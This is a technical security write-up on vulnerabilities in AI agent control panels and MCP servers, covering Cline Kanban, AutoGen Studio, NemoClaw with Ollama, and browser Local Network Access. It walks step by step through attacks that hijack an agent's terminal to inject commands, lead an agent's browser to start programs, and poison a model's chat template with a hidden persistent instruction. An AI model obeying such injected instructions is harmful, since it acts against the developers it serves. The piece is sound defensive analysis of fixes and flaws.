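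An attacker who can do that without an Origin header already runs a program on the user's machine. If the program runs under another user's account, the strength of the secret is the main protection against it. OpenClaw's security audit warns about tokens and passwords shorter than 24 characters, but a long password can still be easy to guess. The documentation recommends generating the secret from 32 random bytes, which gives 256 bits of randomness.

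## Cline and AutoGen Studio, mid-2026: no check, and a check the agent's own browser may pass

OpenClaw's developers needed several releases to make an Origin check cover every browser. Cline's Kanban panel had no Origin check and no token when Layani described it on 7 May 2026. In June, Microsoft (2026) published AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, a control panel for experimenting with groups of agents. In this attack, an agent rather than the developer opened the hostile page. Microsoft's explanation of how the page got past an Origin check doesn't match how browsers work, but an agent can get past such a check in other ways.

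### Cline's three WebSockets

Kanban's server offered three WebSockets on port 3484:

| Address | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `/api/runtime/ws` | Sends a snapshot of the workspace, then live updates |
| `/api/terminal/io` | Carries text to and from the agent's terminal |
| `/api/terminal/control` | Takes commands about a session, such as one to stop it |

The server accepted any valid handshake on all three. OSV's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026), the public entry for CVE-2026-44211, includes the code that handled new connections to the workspace stream. The code checked that the path was right, then accepted the connection whatever the Origin header contained.

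A client that wanted to write to a terminal had to give a task ID and a workspace ID in the URL. An outsider wouldn't know them, but the server sent both to anyone connected to the workspace stream. An attack went like this:

1. The developer opens a hostile page while Kanban is running. The page connects to `/api/runtime/ws` and receives the snapshot.
2. The page waits. When the agent starts work on a task, the server announces the session on the same connection, with its task ID and workspace ID.
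3. The page opens `/api/terminal/io` with those IDs in the URL.
4. It sends an instruction followed by a carriage return, the character that the Enter key produces.
5. The agent receives the instruction as a message from the developer and carries it out.

The IDs identified the session a client wanted but did not establish whether the client had any right to it. In Kanban, read access made write access possible.

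The page could read the workspace whenever Kanban was running, but it could run commands only during an active agent session. This limit gave little protection, because developers start Kanban to give the agent tasks, and the page could wait for a session to start. Layani's demonstration page ran on a remote server, monitored every task and took over each new session. It made macOS display a dialog box to prove that the attack worked. Layani tested the attack in Chrome, Firefox and Arc.

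The developer had little chance of discovering the attack afterwards. Kanban didn't log the Origin of connections, so its records could not show that a page from another origin had connected. Layani adds that security software would detect only the agent starting a shell command, which coding agents do routinely.

### Why text in the terminal amounted to a command

MCP Inspector's proxy had started whatever program a request named. Attacking Kanban was less direct because the attacker's text went to a language model, whose output determined what happened next.

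In practice this made little difference. Coding agents are built to carry out their users' requests, and running a shell command is an ordinary request. A model may be less likely to follow instructions it finds in a web page or a file, but this text came through the developer's own channel, so the model had no sign that anyone else had written it.

The agent would normally ask the developer before running the command. Cline's "bypass permissions" setting, on by default, turned off that prompt, so anyone who could type into the terminal could run commands with the developer's privileges.

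Layani writes that turning the setting off addresses the risk. Doing so would help against an attacker who sends one message blindly, but the terminal connection carries the agent's output as well as its input. If Cline's approval prompt appears in the same terminal, the hostile page can read it and send an approval.

### Which versions of Cline are affected

Layani (2026) found the flaw in version 0.1.59 of `kanban`, a separate package that Cline's command-line tool installs and starts. Layani's blog post *Cross the Cline*, last updated on 21 May, lists 0.1.66 as the fixed version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives the same two numbers. Nobody has published the status of the versions in between, so the safest assumption is that they are vulnerable.

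The text of the OSV entry describes the flaw correctly, but the machine-readable fields list a different package, `cline`, with 2.13.0 as the last affected version and no fixed version. That number probably came from Layani's test machine, which had `cline` 2.13.0 installed. OSV last changed the entry on 9 June, after Layani's post had named the fix.

Many companies use tools that compare their installed packages with such databases. A tool that relied on this entry would miss the vulnerable `kanban` 0.1.59 on a computer with a newer `cline`. It would also keep warning about `cline` 2.13.0 on a computer that already had the repaired `kanban`. Developers should check the version of `kanban` itself.

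The severity scores also differ slightly, with Layani giving 9.7 and OSV 9.6. OSV shows how it reached its score, which takes into account that the victim has to open a page.

Neither Layani nor Infosecurity Magazine describes what version 0.1.66 changed. The advisory had recommended an Origin check and a random token created at startup. Kanban's page would receive the token when it loaded and then put it in the URL of each WebSocket. An exact Origin check alone would have stopped Layani's attack. The token would not have kept out other programs on the computer, because they could have read it from Kanban's page.

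### AutoGen Studio: the agent opens the page

AutoGen is Microsoft Research's framework for building systems of several agents, and AutoGen Studio is a web interface for trying them out. Microsoft's introduction, *AutoGen Studio*, calls the interface a research prototype and warns against using it in production. By default, the server listens only on localhost.

Microsoft's security researchers tested the attack with a small agent that summarizes web pages. The agent takes a URL from the user and opens it in a headless browser, which is a browser without a window that another program controls. AutoGen Studio was running on the same workstation. The attack had four steps:

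1. The user asks the agent to summarize a page that the attacker controls.
2. The agent's browser loads the page and runs its script.
3. The script opens a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio on localhost. The URL names a program to start.
4. AutoGen Studio starts that program under the developer's account.

In the researchers' test, AutoGen Studio itself, not the agent or the agent's browser, started the Windows calculator, which appeared within seconds. A link in a comment on a news site or an instruction hidden in other text could also lead an agent to the page, without a user submitting the URL.

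Once the page was open, the browser ran its script as it would any other page's, with no further involvement from the language model. A model that ignored every hostile instruction in the page's text would still have opened the page to summarize it. Microsoft says that Prompt Shields, its filter for hostile instructions, may catch an attempt to steer the agent to a page but does not intercept the page's script.

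Microsoft attributes the attack to three weaknesses in the WebSocket that AutoGen Studio used for MCP. The server took the program's name from the URL, it did not require a login on that address, and its list of permitted origins included localhost.

### A program name in the URL

Like Inspector, AutoGen Studio had to start the MCP servers that developers wanted to use, so it needed each program's name and arguments. Its page put these in the WebSocket URL as base64, a plain-text format that anyone can encode or decode.

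The URL was a convenient place for the program's name. *WebSocket Authentication* explains that the browser's function for opening a WebSocket accepts only a URL and a list of subprotocols, which are names for message formats. But with the name in the URL, anyone who can make a browser open a URL can also choose the program. The page could instead have sent the name as the first message on the connection, which would have kept it out of server logs, but a hostile page could have sent the same message.

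The server did not check that the program was an MCP server. Microsoft recommends an allowlist of programs, which would have blocked the calculator. An allowlist gives less protection if it includes a general-purpose interpreter. PowerShell and Bash, which Microsoft gives as examples of dangerous programs, run any code passed to them as an argument, and Python can do the same. A useful allowlist therefore has to cover the arguments too, or let the client pick from complete commands that the developer has already saved.

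### A login that skipped the MCP addresses

AutoGen Studio has an optional login through GitHub, Microsoft or Google's Firebase. Middleware, code that runs before a request reaches its handler, checks the login, but it skipped this check for every address beginning with `/api/ws` or `/api/mcp`. According to Microsoft, the middleware could not check WebSocket handshakes in the same way as ordinary requests, so the developers meant each WebSocket's own code to check the login. The code for the MCP WebSocket did not perform that check.

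A developer who turned on the GitHub login therefore protected the ordinary routes but not the one that started programs. They would have had no reason to suspect this, because Microsoft, which called the login experimental, told users in its instructions that WebSocket connections required a token in the URL.

The exception covered every address under a prefix, including any that developers added later, so a developer who forgot to add a check created an open route. If the shared code had refused requests to these addresses until a handler declared its own check, forgetting the check would have broken the feature, and someone would have noticed.

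### Did the page pass an Origin check?

Microsoft writes that the MCP WebSocket accepted connections only from `http://127.0.0.1` and `http://localhost`, and that this would stop a hostile page in the developer's own browser. It argues that the agent's browser is different because the agent runs on the workstation and anything it loads "inherits the localhost identity". The Hacker News (2026) repeats this explanation.

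Browsers do not assign origins in that way. The Origin header names the page that opens the connection, not the computer on which the browser runs. The developer's browser runs on the same computer too, and Microsoft accepts that the check works there. A program that steers a headless browser to a page doesn't change the page's origin. Microsoft gives the test page an address at `attacker.example`, so the handshake should have contained these lines:

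```
GET /api/mcp/ws/... HTTP/1.1
Host: localhost:8081
Origin: http://attacker.example
Connection: Upgrade
Upgrade: websocket
```

The page's script could not have changed the Origin line, and a server that compared that line with the list would have refused the connection. Microsoft contradicts itself when it states that the script's origin is whatever the agent navigated to, and then that the connection satisfies a list containing only local addresses.

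Yet the calculator started, so something else must have let the connection through. The server may never have applied the list to this WebSocket. In the part of the connection-handling code that Microsoft published, the server reads the URL and then starts the program without checking the Origin, although the excerpt may be shortened. Microsoft also classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation". If the list belonged to the server's CORS settings, it would have had no effect on WebSocket connections. Materialize's *validate_origin*, which documents an Origin check in the database company's MCP server, warns that CORS settings only control response headers and that the server needs its own check.

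The other possibility is that the server compared origins loosely and the test page actually came from a local address. Microsoft ran the whole demonstration on one workstation, so the page may have been served from another localhost port. A check that ignored the port would have accepted that page, but an attacker on the internet could not have relied on this.

The list supports one of these two explanations. The panel's own page has the origin `http://localhost:8081`, including the port, so an exact comparison with `http://localhost` would have refused it. The server therefore either compared loosely or did not compare at all. A loose comparison might also have accepted a look-alike domain from any browser.

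The repair doesn't show which explanation is right. Microsoft's commit list describes the change, b047730, as hardening the MCP WebSocket endpoint, and Microsoft explains two repairs, neither of which concerns Origin. The Origin header that the server received during the test would show which is right, but Microsoft doesn't report it.

The test shows that a page in an agent's browser could make AutoGen Studio start a program, but not that the page passed a working Origin check. Developers who take Microsoft's explanation literally might conclude that Origin checks are useless against pages that agents open, but an exact check should stop those pages.

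### The two repairs

AutoGen's maintainers removed the MCP addresses from the login exception. They also stopped the WebSocket from accepting a program in its URL. The client now sends the program's name and arguments in a separate POST request, and the server stores them under a random ID. The client then opens the WebSocket with that ID, which works only once, and the server refuses unknown IDs.

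Removing the exception helps only if the developer has turned on the login. Without a login, protection against a hostile page depends on the ID. A page that managed to send the POST would still have to read the ID from the server's response, which the same-origin policy prevents unless the server's CORS headers allow it. This assumes that the server chooses the ID, as Microsoft's description implies.

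If the login is off, a non-browser program on the same machine could send the POST, read the ID and open the WebSocket. Based on Microsoft's description, it could still use the repaired panel to start other programs, but with two requests instead of one. Microsoft recommends a program allowlist to other developers but does not mention one among the repairs.

### Which AutoGen Studio packages had the flaw

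Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. That is true of the stable release, 0.4.2.2, which developers get by default. Microsoft searched all 55 Python files in that release and found no trace of the MCP WebSocket.

The Hacker News found the vulnerable code in two pre-releases on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, both still available in June 2026. The installer skips pre-releases unless the developer asks for them, so few people may have installed one. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, a page of download statistics, dates 0.4.3.dev2 to 23 July 2025. It lists about 32,000 recent monthly downloads for the whole package, but that figure doesn't show how many were pre-releases.

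Microsoft's post is also inconsistent on this point. Microsoft attributes the login exception for `/api/mcp` to "the version on PyPI", but reports finding no mention of `/api/mcp` in its search of 0.4.2.2. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to a pre-release.

The maintainers added the fix to the source code on 11 March 2026, but when Microsoft published the attack on 18 June, PyPI still had no fixed version with MCP support. Anyone who had installed a pre-release had to build AutoGen Studio from the current source code or go back to the stable release and lose MCP support. Microsoft reported no attacks on real users, according to The Hacker News.

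### An agent is a local client

Although Microsoft's explanation of the Origin check is wrong, it is right to warn more broadly that an agent that reads untrusted pages can pass an attacker's instructions to a control panel on the same machine. The agent can do this through a web page or by other means.

Microsoft's list of risky tools includes those that let an agent execute code. If a hostile page gets an agent to write and run a short program, that program can connect to the panel without a browser and send any Origin header, including the panel's own, or none. Heroku's *WebSocket Security* advises servers to expect arbitrary data because it is easy to open a WebSocket outside a browser. Materialize's check lets requests without an Origin header through, so a program could pass it by omitting the header.

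An agent with a browser could also open the panel's page and click its buttons. The browser would then correctly report the panel's own origin, and so pass the Origin check.

| How the attacker reaches the panel | Origin header | Exact Origin check | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile page's script runs in the agent's browser | The hostile page's | Refuses | Refuses |
| The agent opens the panel's page and uses it | The panel's | Accepts | Refuses, unless the browser or the page supplies it |
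| The agent runs a program that connects to the panel | Anything, or none | Accepts if the program fakes or omits it | Refuses, unless the program finds the token |

Opening the panel or running a program requires the attacker to mislead the model, which may not work every time, whereas the script in the hostile page only requires a visit to that page. An Origin check blocks the script, the most dependable of the three routes, so it is still worth having on a machine with a browsing agent.

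For the other two, the panel needs a secret that the agent doesn't have. Keeping a secret from an agent is harder than keeping one from a website, because an agent running under the developer's account can usually read the developer's files. It could find the token in a lock file like the one the Claude Code extension uses, or fetch a panel page that contains it. An agent that controls the developer's everyday browser might not need to look for the token, because that browser may already be logged in to the panel.

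Microsoft therefore recommends running the browsing agent under a different user account, or in a separate container or virtual machine. A different account can keep the agent away from the developer's files, but the agent can normally still reach the same loopback address, so the panel also needs a login. A container normally has its own loopback address, so a page opened in its browser can't reach the panel at 127.0.0.1. Microsoft also suggests a firewall rule that blocks outside traffic to port 8081, but that wouldn't stop AutoJack, whose connection never leaves the machine. The rule might also cover the wrong port, because Microsoft's post calls 8081 the default while PyPI's *AutoGen Studio* page gives 8080.

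## Host allowlists in agent tool servers, 2025 to 2026

OpenClaw, Cline and AutoGen Studio each had flaws in code their own developers wrote. Many developers build MCP servers on a shared library for their programming language. Several of these libraries did not check the Host header by default, so a server built on one was open to DNS rebinding unless its developer added a check.

Only MCP servers that listen for HTTP requests were vulnerable. A browser can't reach those that use standard input and output.

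### What the MCP specification asks of servers

The MCP specification warns about DNS rebinding. According to Rapid7, it advises servers to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) notes that MCP's security guidance also recommends against running a local HTTP server without authentication.

Checking the Origin header blocks tool calls made through DNS rebinding only if the server compares the header with a fixed list of allowed origins, not with the request's own Host header.

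Jenkins, a widely used server for building and testing software, computed the expected origin for one of its WebSockets from the Host header or a similar header that proxies add. GCVE's *Reliance on Reverse DNS Resolution for a Security-Critical Action*, a page that collects advisories about related flaws, lists Jenkins versions 2.442 through 2.554 as vulnerable to DNS rebinding for this reason. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.555, in March 2026.

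### Libraries and tools that lacked the check

The table shows four repairs. The year in a CVE number is roughly when someone reserved the number for the flaw.

| Software | Flaw | Repaired version | What the repair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP library for Python | CVE-2025-66416 | 1.23.0 | Turns on rebinding protection by default for some local servers |
| Playwright MCP | CVE-2025-9611 | 0.0.40 | Refuses hosts that are not on a configurable list |
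| MCP library for Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | 1.4.0 | Accepts only loopback names by default |
| MCP Toolbox | CVE-2026-11624 | 0.25.0 | Adds a Host list that accepts every host by default |

Miggo explains that a hostile page could use DNS rebinding to send commands to Playwright MCP, which lets an agent operate a web browser. The Java library had the same weakness. According to GitLab's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*, an attacker could call any of a server's tools as if they were an agent connected to it.

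The Python library could already protect a server against rebinding, but only if the developer configured it. Since version 1.23.0, a server built with FastMCP, the library's simpler interface, has had the protection automatically if it starts on 127.0.0.1 or localhost. Developers who build a server from the library's lower-level parts, or start a FastMCP server on 0.0.0.0, still have to configure the protection themselves. GitLab published its advisory on 2 December 2025.

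### How the Rust library's list works

The official Rust library, rmcp, received its repair on 9 April 2026. Mondoo, a security company, describes how the new check works:

1. The server reads the host name from the request's Host header.
2. It compares the name with a list that contains `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`, the loopback address in IPv6.
3. If the name is not on the list, the server refuses the request with status 403.

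A developer can supply a different allowlist or turn the check off. Mondoo advises against turning it off unless a proxy in front of the server checks the Host header instead.

Mondoo and Rapid7 both write that a hostile website could send "authenticated requests" to servers without a host allowlist. That wording is misleading, because DNS rebinding doesn't give the website any credentials.

The Python default depends on the address where the server listens, but Mondoo does not make the Rust default depend on it. If a developer opens a Rust server to the office network, clients that use the machine's network name get an error until the developer adds that name to the allowlist. A Python server opened the same way gives no error, so its developer may never notice that the protection is off.

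### MCP Toolbox: a check that starts switched off

MCP Toolbox is Google's open-source server for connecting agents to databases. Version 0.25.0 added an `--allowed-hosts` option, but its default, `*`, accepts every host. According to Rapid7, the developers chose this default to avoid breaking existing installations. The server prints a warning at startup if the user leaves it unchanged.

Someone who upgrades and changes nothing else is therefore as exposed as before, although a tool that only compares version numbers would report the flaw as fixed. The older option for allowed origins also defaults to `*`. If it controls the server's CORS headers, as its name suggests, a hostile page may be able to call the server at 127.0.0.1 directly and read the responses without DNS rebinding.

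The developers' concern was reasonable, because people often share a database server and reach it under names the developers can't predict. But they could have turned the check on only for servers that listen on a loopback address, as the Python library's developers did. Nearly every legitimate client of such a server uses a loopback name, so few installations would have broken.

### dynoxide: a Host check that left request forgery open

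dynoxide is a small database server that agents can use through MCP. It used rmcp, so versions 0.9.3 to 0.9.12 had the library's flaw whenever a user turned on the HTTP interface. A rebinding page could read, change or delete any data in the tables. The developers learned of the problem from Dependabot, a GitHub service that warns about vulnerable dependencies, and published their advisory on 18 May 2026, 39 days after the library's repair.

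Upgrading rmcp gave dynoxide the default Host list, which stopped DNS rebinding. The developers then noticed that the list did not prevent cross-site request forgery and that dynoxide was not checking the Origin header. They added a list of allowed origins and released both fixes in version 0.9.13.

The advisory, as GCVE reproduces it, does not show that an attacker could have exploited the gap. The attack would have worked only if dynoxide also read bodies that were not labelled as JSON, because a JSON label triggers a preflight. Checking requests against a list of allowed Origins blocks the attack whether or not dynoxide reads such bodies.

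The new check allows requests without an Origin header, so command-line clients such as Claude Code work as before. The developers also wrote the Host list into dynoxide's configuration, in case a later version of rmcp changes its default.

### NemoClaw: a container switches off a Host check

A setting that seems unrelated to security can disable a program's Host check. This happened in Ollama, whose developers had added the check in 2024 after Doussot's report.

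NemoClaw is NVIDIA's open-source package for running OpenClaw and similar agents inside a sandbox called OpenShell, which restricts the files, processes and network connections an agent can use. NVIDIA released it in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). The agent's language model can run on the user's computer, served by Ollama.

OpenShell runs its sandboxes in Docker containers. A container normally has its own loopback address, so the agent couldn't reach Ollama at 127.0.0.1. NemoClaw got around this by starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes how this affected Ollama's defences. The flaw is CVE-2026-65105.

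Ollama's API has no login and relies on two checks to keep web pages out:

- The Host check accepts `localhost`, the machine's own name, and names that end in `.localhost`, `.local` or `.internal`.
- The Origin check accepts origins on a list, requests without an Origin header, and requests in which Origin matches Host.

Ollama skips the Host check when it listens on any address other than loopback. Its developers probably added this exception because other computers may reach a shared server under names that Ollama doesn't recognize. That left NemoClaw's users with only the Origin check, which accepts DNS rebinding requests because their Origin and Host match.

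| Request to Ollama | Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1 | Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| POST from a hostile page, sent to 127.0.0.1 | The Origin check refuses it | The Origin check refuses it |
| POST from a hostile page after rebinding | The Host check refuses it | Ollama accepts it |
| Request from a program on another computer | It can't connect | Ollama accepts it |

Ollama could have stopped the rebound POST with either of two small changes: keeping the Host check on for every address, or comparing Origin only with its list of allowed origins.

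The attack in the last row of the table doesn't require a web page. Any device on the same network could use the API, as fdzdev had also pointed out. NemoClaw's installer made this easy to miss because it printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434". The address was correct, but a user could reasonably have assumed from the message that nobody else could connect.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

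Once the page had access, it could carry out the attacks Doussot described in 2024, such as deleting models or using the victim's hardware. It could also read the machine's name and upload models under the victim's account. Itach and Luz looked for a way to influence the agent itself.

An agent sends its model a list of messages that normally begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions from the agent's developers. Ollama lets anyone with API access store a default system prompt with a model, so the researchers first tried putting their instruction there. This failed because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one.

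They then changed the chat template. A language model works on one continuous text, so Ollama has to turn the list of messages into such a text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The template tells it how. The attack went like this:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain, which the attacker serves on port 11434. The attacker then rebinds the domain to 127.0.0.1.
2. The page asks Ollama for the model's details, which include its current template.
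3. The page adds an instruction to the template, so that Ollama will append it to every system message, and leaves the rest as it was.
4. The page sends the changed template back, and Ollama saves it as part of the model.

From then on, OpenClaw sends its usual system prompt, and Ollama adds the attacker's sentence before passing the prompt to the model. The instruction stays in place after the user starts a new conversation or closes the hostile page, and it affects every other program that uses the same model.

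The rebinding page needed access only once, because the model carried the instruction into all later work.

Anyone with access to the API can read the template, as the page does, so Itach and Luz go too far in calling the change invisible to programs that use the API. A user who had saved the original template could compare the two, and eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping such a record. Few users are likely to have one, and the model's name and size do not reveal the change.

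### What the demonstration proved

In their video, Itach and Luz sent OpenClaw a simple prompt and got a normal answer. They then opened the hostile page in a browser, returned to the sandbox and sent the same prompt. The new answer contained a marker specified in their hidden instruction.

Luz told The Hacker News that the team had tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox (*A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026). The result may not hold for browsers that ask the user before a website contacts the local machine. The Hacker News knew of no attacks on real users as of 25 August 2026.

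The marker shows that the model received the instruction and followed it. The researchers also list more harmful instructions that the demonstration did not cover, such as inserting security flaws into code or keeping quiet about them. A model might follow those less reliably than a request to add a harmless word.

The changed template was new, and so was the way another company's installer had disabled the earlier repair. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, told SiliconANGLE that the new part was aiming DNS rebinding at a local model server without a login, but Doussot had done that to the same model server two years earlier.

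### Why the sandbox did not help

OpenShell's sandbox limits what the agent can do to the computer, but this attack started outside the sandbox, where the browser and Ollama both ran. The hidden instruction then reached the agent in the model's answers, which the sandbox has to let through. The sandbox had also created the opening for the attack, because Ollama listened on every interface only so that the container could reach it.

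The sandbox could still limit the damage. A misled agent could not read files that the sandbox blocked, and Itach and Luz acknowledge that it could send data to an attacker only if it had outbound network access.

People give agents access to systems outside the computer so that the agents can do useful work. An agent may be able to change a company's source code, start its build systems or use its cloud accounts, and a sandbox on a laptop does not protect those. Luz told Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw* (2026) that the "blast radius of an AI system is its authorizations, not its isolation". That is mostly right for this attack, though a network rule in the sandbox can stop the agent from using some of those authorizations.

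### Which versions of NemoClaw are affected

The published version numbers conflict. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. According to eSecurity Planet, NVIDIA's bulletin covers only Linux, lists 0.0.25 as the last affected version and links the fix to that same version. Users who can't check their copy's source code are safer assuming that every version before 0.0.35 is vulnerable.

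NVIDIA rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10, but its description of the flaw fits the exposure to the local network better than the browser attack. According to the public record, as reproduced in stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw*, the attacker must be on an adjacent network, the user doesn't have to do anything, and the attacker can't alter data. In the browser attack, the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, the user has to open a page, and the attacker alters the model. A company that relied on the record might conclude that a trusted office network was enough protection.

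### How NemoClaw now connects the container

On macOS and Linux, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama on 127.0.0.1 and starts a separate proxy on port 11435 for the container. The proxy listens on every interface but requires a token. According to NVIDIA's *Set Up Ollama*, NemoClaw generates the token from 24 random bytes and stores it in a file only the user's account can read. OpenShell adds the token to each request as it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never has it.

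In an earlier guide, NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, the proxy required a token for every request except `GET /api/tags`, which lists the installed models. This exception let health checks work without a token, but any computer on the network could also have read the list. In the current guide, the proxy requires the token for that request too, and the health check accepts a refusal as a sign that the proxy is running.

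The fix took longer on Windows. Many Windows users run NemoClaw in WSL, a part of Windows that runs Linux programs, and connect it to Ollama on the Windows side. On 25 August, Luz said this setup had no fix, only a warning that NVIDIA had added in version 0.0.34. NVIDIA's instructions at the time still set Ollama to 0.0.0.0.

NVIDIA has since changed NemoClaw to start the Windows copy of Ollama on 127.0.0.1. The container reaches it through `host.docker.internal`, Docker Desktop's name for the computer outside the container. This name passes Ollama's Host check because it ends in `.internal`, so Ollama never had to listen on every interface on Docker Desktop.

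Before using a copy of Ollama on Windows, NemoClaw also sends it a request with an untrusted Host header and continues only if Ollama answers with status 403. Because this tests how Ollama responds, it works even if someone has changed Ollama's settings by hand. Such a change was likely because, according to The Hacker News, Ollama's instructions in August were still to set the address to 0.0.0.0 when running inside WSL or a container.

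The Windows arrangement has no token. The Host check blocks web pages that use DNS rebinding, but any other program on the computer can still use the API and change the template.

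## Browsers ask before a site contacts the local machine, 2021 to 2026

The fixes to agent tools all changed the server or its page. Browser makers have tried to stop hostile requests before they reach a local server. Google's first attempt, Private Network Access, had the browser ask the server for permission, and its replacement, Local Network Access, has the browser ask the user instead.

### Private Network Access asked the server

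Google's developers first called their proposal CORS-RFC1918, after the standard that reserves private addresses such as 192.168.0.1. They submitted it for review in November 2020, according to W3C TAG's *Private Network Access (aka CORS-RFC1918)* (2020).

Under the proposal, the browser would send a preflight containing `Access-Control-Request-Private-Network: true` before any request from a public website to a private address. It would send the real request only if the server replied with `Access-Control-Allow-Private-Network: true`. This rule would have applied even to a forged plain-text `POST /run`, which normally needs no preflight. The example panel doesn't return the new header, so the browser would not have sent the instruction.

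Many legitimate servers didn't return it either, and each would have needed an update. Encryption caused more trouble, as Luo describes in *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*. From version 94, released in 2021, Chrome stopped public websites without HTTPS from contacting private addresses. Sites that moved to HTTPS then ran into mixed-content blocking, which stops an HTTPS page from loading unencrypted content. Printers and routers often couldn't move to HTTPS too, because they couldn't get a certificate. Chrome 124 offered a permission prompt to get around this, but the device had to send two more headers with its name and an ID.

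A server's consent also proves little if the server is working with the website. Van Ieperen's master's thesis, *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), gives the example of Meta and Yandex, whose Android apps ran local servers that exchanged tracking data with scripts on websites. Those servers could have sent the required header. Researchers disclosed the tracking in June 2025, and Google (2025) announced Local Network Access on 9 June, although work on it had begun earlier.

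Asking the user for permission protects old servers that nobody will update. The drawback is that the browser doesn't check whether the server allows requests from websites.

### How Local Network Access decides

*Local Network Access*, the draft specification, sorts addresses into public, local and loopback, from most to least public. A page needs permission to contact an address less public than the one it came from. If a page at `https://attacker.example` requests `/status` from the example panel, the browser does the following:

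1. When it loads the page, it records that the page came from a public address.
2. When the script makes its request, the browser connects to 127.0.0.1 and classifies that address as loopback.
3. It checks that the page is a secure context, which for an ordinary website means that it uses HTTPS. If not, the request fails without a prompt.
4. It looks for an earlier decision by the user about this site, and asks if there is none.
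5. It sends the request only if the user has agreed.

The HTTPS requirement doesn't keep attackers out, since they can get a certificate for their own domain. It matters more for DNS rebinding.

The browser connects before it asks for permission, so a site can send a little information to the local machine without it. Van Ieperen found that when Chrome sent an HTTPS request to a plain HTTP server, the failed attempt to set up encryption delivered the requested host name without a prompt. A website could use this to pass an identifier to a cooperating program, but not to command an agent, because the panel never receives an HTTP request.

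MDN lists separate permissions for local and loopback addresses. The specification lets each browser decide whether a permission covers every local server or only one. If it covers every server, a user who lets a site connect to a media player also lets it connect to the agent's panel. A script that the page imports can use the permission, but a frame from another site can use it only if the page passes it on.

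Companies can set this permission for their employees with two Chrome policies described in *Intent to Ship* (Thompson, 2025). `LocalNetworkAccessAllowedForUrls` grants it to listed sites, and `LocalNetworkAccessBlockedForUrls` denies it. An asterisk in the first policy restores the old behaviour for every site, so an administrator who uses the asterisk to get rid of one prompt also removes the protection from every developer in the company.

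### The rollout in Chrome, Edge and Firefox

Google turned the restrictions on in Chrome 142 in October 2025, one version later than planned because of a bug that could break Wi-Fi login pages on Android. The restrictions covered requests made by scripts, images and other resources, and pages loaded in frames. Microsoft turned them on by default in Edge 143.

Chrome's permission prompt did not cover WebSockets at first, although the attacks on the Claude Code extension, OpenClaw, Kanban and AutoGen Studio all used them. Google planned to add them in Chrome 144 but postponed the change to Chrome 147, released in April 2026, because of the holidays and concerns from companies. Researchers published both OpenClaw attacks during this delay, when even a fully updated Chrome would have opened the WebSocket without asking. Layani published an account of the Kanban attack a month after Chrome 147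 was released, but the successful test in Chrome probably used an earlier version.

Google also scheduled Chrome 147 to apply the same restriction to WebTransport, a newer kind of lasting connection, according to Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship*. None of the agent tools discussed here relied on WebTransport.

Mozilla introduced the restrictions more gradually, starting in Firefox 147 with users who had set tracking protection to Strict. In April 2026, it announced them for everyone in the Firefox 150 release notes, but LWN (2026) reported that Mozilla removed the announcement a day later. The restrictions became the default for all users in Firefox 153 on 21 July, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026).

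Firefox 154 extended these permission prompts to WebSockets, CyberInsider reported. MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) lists the release date as 18 August. The prompts probably still didn't cover WebTransport, because Mozilla left its WebTransport tests switched off when it made the WebSocket change.

### Safari blocks some requests for another reason

Safari's engine, WebKit, had no such prompt by late July 2026. Its developers created a setting for the feature in June 2025 (Gower, 2025, *Create Feature Flag for Local Network Access*). Thirteen months later they were still adding the check itself, and in place of the prompt they had a stand-in that worked only in tests (Gower, 2026, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*).

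Safari stops an HTTPS page from loading resources from `http://127.0.0.1` because it treats them as mixed content. Chrome and Firefox make an exception for loopback addresses, since traffic to them never crosses a network. Safari became stricter in 2024. A user reported that a newer version blocked a local image that Safari 17.5 had loaded with a warning (WebKit, 2024).

This defense helps if an attacker gets a script into a reputable HTTPS site, but it doesn't stop attackers who serve their own page over plain HTTP. Developers pointed out this gap in the discussion under Mohanathas's bug report *Don't treat loopback addresses* (2017). The defense doesn't stop DNS rebinding either, because that attack uses a plain HTTP page.

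### How often websites contact the local machine

Before extending the prompt to WebSockets, Google measured how many pages would trigger it. Hubert Chao, a Chrome developer, reported in the *Intent to Ship* discussion (Chromestatus, 2026) that roughly 0.1% of page loads opened a WebSocket to a local or loopback address, a share that had been steady for months. He added that some of these connections were fraud or abuse checks, which probably inflated the figure.

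That is one page load in a thousand. If the connections were spread evenly, someone who opened 100 pages a day would encounter one about every ten days. Browsers can remember the user's decision, so prompts should appear less often than that, but many would come from sites with no obvious reason to contact the user's computer.

Van Ieperen surveyed 45,000 popular websites and found similar purposes. Some sites looked for automated browsers or remote-control software by trying the ports those programs use. Others tried to connect to their own desktop application, or still contained addresses from a developer's test server. Van Ieperen warns that users who see too many permission prompts may start accepting all of them.

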